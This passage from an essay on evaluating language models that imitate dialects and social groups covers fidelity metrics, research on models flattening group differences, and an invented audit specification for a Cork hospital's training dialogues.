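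The article covers only high-risk systems, so most imitation falls outside it. According to the National Law Review, high-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A system's use matters more than its technology in deciding whether it is high-risk. For example, the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* lists systems that decide admissions. The obligations have not yet taken effect, and in June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

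### When the average is right and the groups are wrong

Checking that a model matches the average of its target population is not enough, as da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) show in *Population Fidelity*. They took four questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust, from the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people in many countries. They sorted respondents from five countries into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Then they described members of each group to a language model and compared its answers with the respondents' answers.

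Suppose a question has K possible answers in order, from "very happy" to "not at all happy". P_k is the share of a group that chose one of the first k answers, and Q_k is the share in the model's version of that group. The distance between the two is

distance = Σ |P_k − Q_k| / (K − 1), summed over k from 1 to K − 1

This is 0 if the answers match and 1 if everybody in one set is at the top of the scale and everybody in the other is at the bottom. Da Silva and colleagues calculate three scores from it:

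- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between each real group and the model's version of it.
- Adaptability measures whether the groups differ from each other by the right amount. It compares the median distance between pairs of groups in the model with the median among people. If A is the first divided by the second, the score is A or 1/A, whichever is smaller.
- Structure measures whether the right groups differ. It is the rank correlation between the model's list of distances between pairs and the real list, with negative values counted as 0.

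They multiply the three scores and take the cube root, so a zero on any of them makes the combined score zero.

They tested an older model and current ones, including Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in 164 combinations of model version, question and way of obtaining answers. Median accuracy was 0.83, but giving every group the overall average answers was at least as accurate as the model in 157 combinations. Median structure was only 0.06, and structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 combinations.

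Chance must account for some of the poor structure. The groups average only about 39 respondents on the happiness question, so the measured differences between them are partly random, and even a perfect model would score below 1. But a median of 0.06 is probably too low for chance alone to explain. Da Silva and colleagues also trained six of the models on Mexican survey answers. The models' average moved 0.038 closer to the Mexican average, but their combined score within Mexico fell by 0.010, so they answered more like Mexico as a whole without getting better at telling Mexicans apart.

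These are survey answers, chosen from a short list in response to English prompts. Nobody has shown that models misplace dialect features in the same way. The formulas are still easy to apply to speech, because a speaker who picks one of two forms is also choosing from a short list.

In Irish English, "I'm after taking my tablets" means the speaker has just taken them. Consider an invented example in which people in Cork mention something they have just done, and younger adults use *after* 10% of the time, middle-aged people 40% and older people 70%. With only two options, K is 2 and the distance is the difference between two rates. If the three groups are the same size, the average is 40%, and all four models in the table match it exactly.

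| | Younger | Middle-aged | Older | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 40% | 70% | | | | |
| Model with no differences | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with half the differences | 25% | 40% | 55% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Model that swaps middle-aged and older | 10% | 70% | 40% | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that reverses the order | 70% | 40% | 10% | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |

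Among real people, the younger and middle-aged groups differ by 0.3, the middle-aged and older by 0.3, and the younger and older by 0.6. In the model that swaps two groups, these distances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, in the same order. The median is still 0.3, so the adaptability score is perfect, but the rank correlation is −0.5 and the structure score is 0.

The last row shows a weakness in the method. A model that swaps the speech of the young and their grandparents gets the highest combined score of the four. Structure depends only on how far apart the groups are, not on which of them uses the feature more. Accuracy falls because of the swap, but two perfect scores outweigh it. The correlation is also crude with only three groups, since swapping two of them takes it from 1 to −0.5. Someone auditing a few groups should look at the rates and use the scores as a supplement. The scores are more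 useful with hundreds of groups, when there are too many rates to read.

### Flattened groups

Models also often make the members of a group too alike. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people from 16 American groups, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. The people answered open-ended questions, and the models answered the same questions while posing as members of each group. On nearly every measure, the models' answers were less varied than the people's. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 tended to cover only three.

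Wang and colleagues think the training objective erases minority answers because it rewards the most likely text. That describes training on raters' choices better than training on raw text, but all four models had been through some kind of post-training. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's output did not help much, because the text became gibberish before its meanings were as varied as people's.

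Anyone auditing an imitation could use a comparison from the same study. Wang and colleagues also asked outsiders to answer as if they belonged to a group, then measured whether the model's answers were closer to those of members or outsiders. When asked what life is like for someone with impaired vision, the four models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' on 18 of 24 measurements. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The models likely resemble outsiders because text that mentions a disability is often written by people who don't have it. Giving the model a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of members.

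*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lack of variety in answers to the World Values Survey. On happiness, the median distance between groups was 0.115 among people and 0.033 in the model Mixtral, which gives an adaptability of 0.29. The direction of the error also changed unpredictably from topic to topic, so a developer can't measure a model's bias on one subject and use that to correct for it on another.

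Flattening is the usual fault, but models can also exaggerate differences. Of 52 results from da Silva and colleagues for models without the extra national training, 43 showed differences between groups that were too small and nine showed differences that were too large. Only one of those nine had a structure score above 0.1. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) found both errors using data on 2,414 Turkish respondents. When models played these people one at a time and voted in a past election, the largest party's share was 88.0%, compared with the true 42.6%. Asking a model for the whole distribution of answers to survey questions produced a spread 26% to 37% wider than the real one.

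Naming a group in the prompt may change a model's answers very little. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, replaced the entire identity in prompts to Mistral-7B, a small older model. This changed the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their error. Some of the model's internal values reflected which groups hold similar opinions, but that information barely affected its answers.

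An auditor who counts only rates can easily miss flattening inside a group. If everybody in one group uses *after* half the time, and half the people in another group always use it while the rest never do, both groups have a rate of 50%. To tell them apart, the auditor can sort speakers into five bands, from 0–20% up to 80–100%, and apply the distance formula to the bands. The first group is entirely in the middle band and the second is split evenly between the lowest and highest bands, so all four differences in the sum are 0.5 and the distance is 2/4, or 0.5.

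### Writing a target as rates

In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) tried specifying speech by rates instead of labels. They wrote instructions for a model to play eight imaginary customers in tests of customer-service programs. One version described each customer in the usual way, for example as hesitant and apologetic. The other version gave each customer a level, from none to high, for eight features, including questions, hedges such as "maybe", polite phrases and filler words. It also had rules against slipping back into an assistant's tone.

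The score measures whether customers with a higher setting for a feature used it more. It is 1 if the order is always right and 0 if there is no relationship. Using rates instead of ordinary descriptions raised GPT-5 mini's score from 0.15 to 0.57 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.24 to 0.63, but the Gemini and Gemma models stayed close to zero with both. The extra rules explain only part of the gain. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, removing them lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.49, still far above the 0.18 for ordinary descriptions.

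Their second measure is the probability that two conversations by the same customer resemble each other more than two by different customers. They treat 0.5 as the score of a model that doesn't distinguish between customers, and the Gemini and Gemma models scored below that. The design probably explains this. Each customer went through each of five scenarios once, so two conversations by the same customer never share a scenario, while a fifth of the pairs by different customers do. If a shared scenario always made two conversations more alike, a model that didn't distinguish between customers would score 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. Auditors need to work out what a model with no skill would score before judging a result.

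Konnelly and colleagues show that a developer can write a target as rates and check it by counting. Their work doesn't establish that the output resembles anyone's speech, because a linguist set the levels by hand and nobody compared the output with real customers. Their first measure checks only rank order, so a model could hedge ten times too often and still score 1. They warn that faithful output was not always natural. Politeness became an endlessly repeated "Thank you so much!", and hesitation became an "um" at the start of the sentence. Replacing the hand-set levels with rates from recordings would correct the numbers, but someone would still have to read the output to check whether it sounds natural.

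### A specification for one system

In this invented example, a hospital in Cork wants written practice dialogues for nurses who trained abroad. A nurse could make a dangerous mistake by taking "I'm after taking my tablets" to mean that the patient wants them, when the patient has just taken them. The AI writing the dialogues has to speak as a member of a group, so its developer needs a full specification.

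| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help new nurses understand patients; the system does not grade the nurses |
| People included | Adult patients who spent most of their childhood in or near Cork, whatever their ethnicity or first language |
| People excluded | Children, patients who grew up elsewhere, and patients who need an interpreter |
| Register | Conversation with a nurse on a ward, written down in ordinary spelling |
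| Period | Recordings from 2027, with a review in 2032 |
| Sampling frame | The hospital's list of adult patients over twelve months |
| Sample | 150 people drawn at random, 50 from each of three age groups; 30 for development and 120 held out |
| Weights | Each age group's share of the time patients spend on the wards: 10% younger, 30% middle-aged, 60% older |
| Judges | 30 people who grew up in Cork, ten from each age group, with no part in the development or the recordings |
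| Approved by | A named panel of patients, nurses and a linguist, with the date and any dissent |

The rule about childhood avoids the term "native speaker", but it excludes someone who moved to Cork at 20 and has lived there for 50 years, even though nurses will meet patients like her. The panel might reasonably decide to include her. Writing the rule down lets people see that the panel had a choice. The frame should be written down for the same reason, since it misses anyone who avoids hospitals. The recordings need a separate agreement about consent and ownership, because approving a specification doesn't give anyone a right to the patients' voices.

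The system's purpose determines how much weight each age group gets. Suppose younger, middle-aged and older people make up 40%, 40% and 20% of Cork's adults. With the invented rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, residents as a whole use *after* 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 34% of the time. Weighted by time on the wards, the figure is 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.6 × 70 = 55%. Both figures describe Cork correctly, but the hospital needs the ward-weighted one, while a system for writing radio drama would need the one for all residents.

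Ordinary spelling suits the purpose because nurses need to learn the grammar and vocabulary, and respelling every vowel could look like mockery. But dialogues in ordinary spelling won't prepare them for the accent. If the hospital later used the system to grade nurses or decide whom to hire, the system could come under the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the specification would need a new approval.

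The developer should also define failure before anyone sees the output. The system fails if any of these happens:

- For any of five listed features, an age group's rate is more than 15 percentage points from the rate in the held-out recordings.
- The gap between the youngest and oldest groups in their use of *after* is less than half or more than twice the real gap.
- Judges in any age group reject the system's lines much more often than real patients' lines, by 10 percentage points or more.

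The 15-point limit allows for chance variation. If individuals within an age group typically vary by about 20 points, the average of 40 held-out speakers has a margin of error of about 1.96 × 20/√40, or 6 points. Five features and three groups make 15 comparisons. With a 6-point limit, a perfect system would fail at least one comparison by chance about 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵), assuming the errors are independent. With a 15-point limit, it would almost never fail by chance. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size for the overall average from 120 speakers to about 87, which makes that average less precise.

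### The audit

The audit begins with the documentation and brings in human judges last, so that an early failure doesn't waste their time. Some of the steps are established practice, but others are proposals that nobody has tested on a dialect system.

| Step | Established practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Source population | Data statements and datasheets | Comparing them item by item with a specification |
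| 2. Held-out recordings | Counting features; keeping test data apart from training data | Recording the people named in the specification; fixing the limits in advance |
| 3. Spread between groups | Comparing groups of speakers; scoring spread in survey answers | Applying these scores to a model's speech, with a limit for failure |
| 4. Outside speakers | Ratings by native speakers | Judges independent of the developer, with real lines and outsiders' imitations mixed in |

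#### Source population

The auditor begins by listing whose language went into the system. If the developer started from another company's model, much of this will be unknown, and the auditor should write that instead of guessing. The new recordings are easier to check. Suppose the hospital invited 400 patients to recruit its 150, and most of those who declined were in poor health. The sample then represents patients well enough to chat, and the specification should be corrected to say so. The auditor could also look for differences between people who agreed at once and those who needed persuading, much as Labov pursued New Yorkers who had refused an interview.

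#### Held-out recordings

Next, the system generates conversations on the same topics as the 120 held-out recordings, with one imaginary patient for each real one. The developer needs to have split the recordings by speaker, because if one person's sentences were in both the training and held-out sets, the system could do well by copying her. A program can count the features, but somebody should check its counts by hand in both the real and generated conversations, including passages where it found nothing.

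Suppose the system uses *after* in 55% of possible cases, exactly the target. A developer who stopped here would announce a success.

#### Spread between groups

The system's rates are 49% for younger patients, 53% for middle-aged ones and 57% for older ones. These still average 55% when weighted by time on the wards. But the rate for the youngest group should be 10%, so it is off by 39 points, and the gap between youngest and oldest is 8 points instead of 60. The system fails on both measures. Its structure score is a perfect 1 because the age groups are in the right order and evenly spaced, but its adaptability score is only 0.13. Together, these scores show the developer that the differences between groups are in the right places but far too small. The auditor should also sort individual patients into bands, since 40 simulated pensioners who all speak alike would be another failure.

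If the developer repeatedly adjusts the system and retests it on the same recordings, the recordings gradually stop being a fair test, because each attempt reveals a little more about the answers. Keeping half of the held-out speakers for a second audit prevents this but widens the margin of error in both audits.

#### Outside speakers

Counting can't replace judges who know the dialect, as AMIYA's misleading Moroccan scores showed. The Cork judges would read whole conversations, because "I'm after" may be charming once a page but becomes parody when it appears ten times. They would judge separately whether a patient could say this to a nurse, whether they would say it themselves, and whether it seems to mock anyone.

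The judges should not know which conversations are real. If they reject 15% of real patients' lines, a system is doing well if they reject 20% of its lines, but not if they reject 40%, even though they would still be accepting most of them. Including imitations written by people from, say, Dublin would add the comparison that Wang and colleagues made. If the judges can't tell the system's lines from a Dubliner's written imitation of Cork speech, the system has learned a stereotype of Cork.

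The judges should also be independent of the project. AMIYA's judges had helped to organise the competition, and an organiser or employee, even one who judges dialect well, has a reason to want the project to succeed.

### Cost, privacy and a language that changes

Few small companies could afford the full audit, because it requires so much recording and transcription. People seldom mention having just done something, perhaps five times in an hour of talk. At that rate, getting ten instances from each speaker would take two hours of recording, or 300 hours for 150 people. Each hour then takes several more to transcribe. Showing patients short videos and asking what has just happened would be much quicker, but it would change the register from ward conversation to a kind of test.

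A developer who can't pay for new recordings could still write the specification, which takes a few meetings. If they can't fill in the row for the sampling frame, they find that out before spending any money. They could also use an existing national corpus as the reference, provided the specification names that corpus's speakers as the population and no longer claims to represent Cork speech. The effort should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so a hospital has more reason to pay for recordings than the maker of a game with one Irish character.

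Privacy is harder to protect because the details readers need to check a sample also make people recognisable. *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition in Hausa, has a table listing its ten volunteers by Nigerian state, sex, proficiency and occupation. The table has no names, but no two volunteers share the same combination of details, and only one comes from Yobe. A colleague who knew roughly who took part could probably identify most of them. In Cork, three age groups, two sexes, four districts and five kinds of job would make 120 combinations for only 150 people. Being on the list would also reveal that someone had been in hospital.

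Bender and Friedman saw this problem, especially for small groups, and suggested giving ranges instead of exact values and asking speakers what they are willing to have published. The hospital could publish separate totals for age, sex and district, and let only the auditor see how they combine. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, but that loss of openness is less serious than exposing patients. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the 2026 amendments to the European law widen the use of sensitive personal data for finding and correcting bias, though this does not include permission to publish the data.

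Some linguists will object that a specification fixes usage while the language keeps changing, and that nurses might come to treat the dialogues as correct Cork English and real patients' speech as wrong. An unwritten target also reflects usage from when its training text was collected, but nobody knows when it has gone out of date. A better defence is to estimate how fast the target changes. If everyone in Cork kept their present habits for 25 years and the new younger group used *after* 5% of the time, the figure for patients would fall from 55% to about 28%, or roughly one point a year. A review every five years would detect that change long before it reached the limit of 15 points. People may also use *after* more as they get older, in which case the figure would hardly change. The 2027 recordings can't show which is happening, because they record each person at only one age, but a second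 set in 2032 could begin to.
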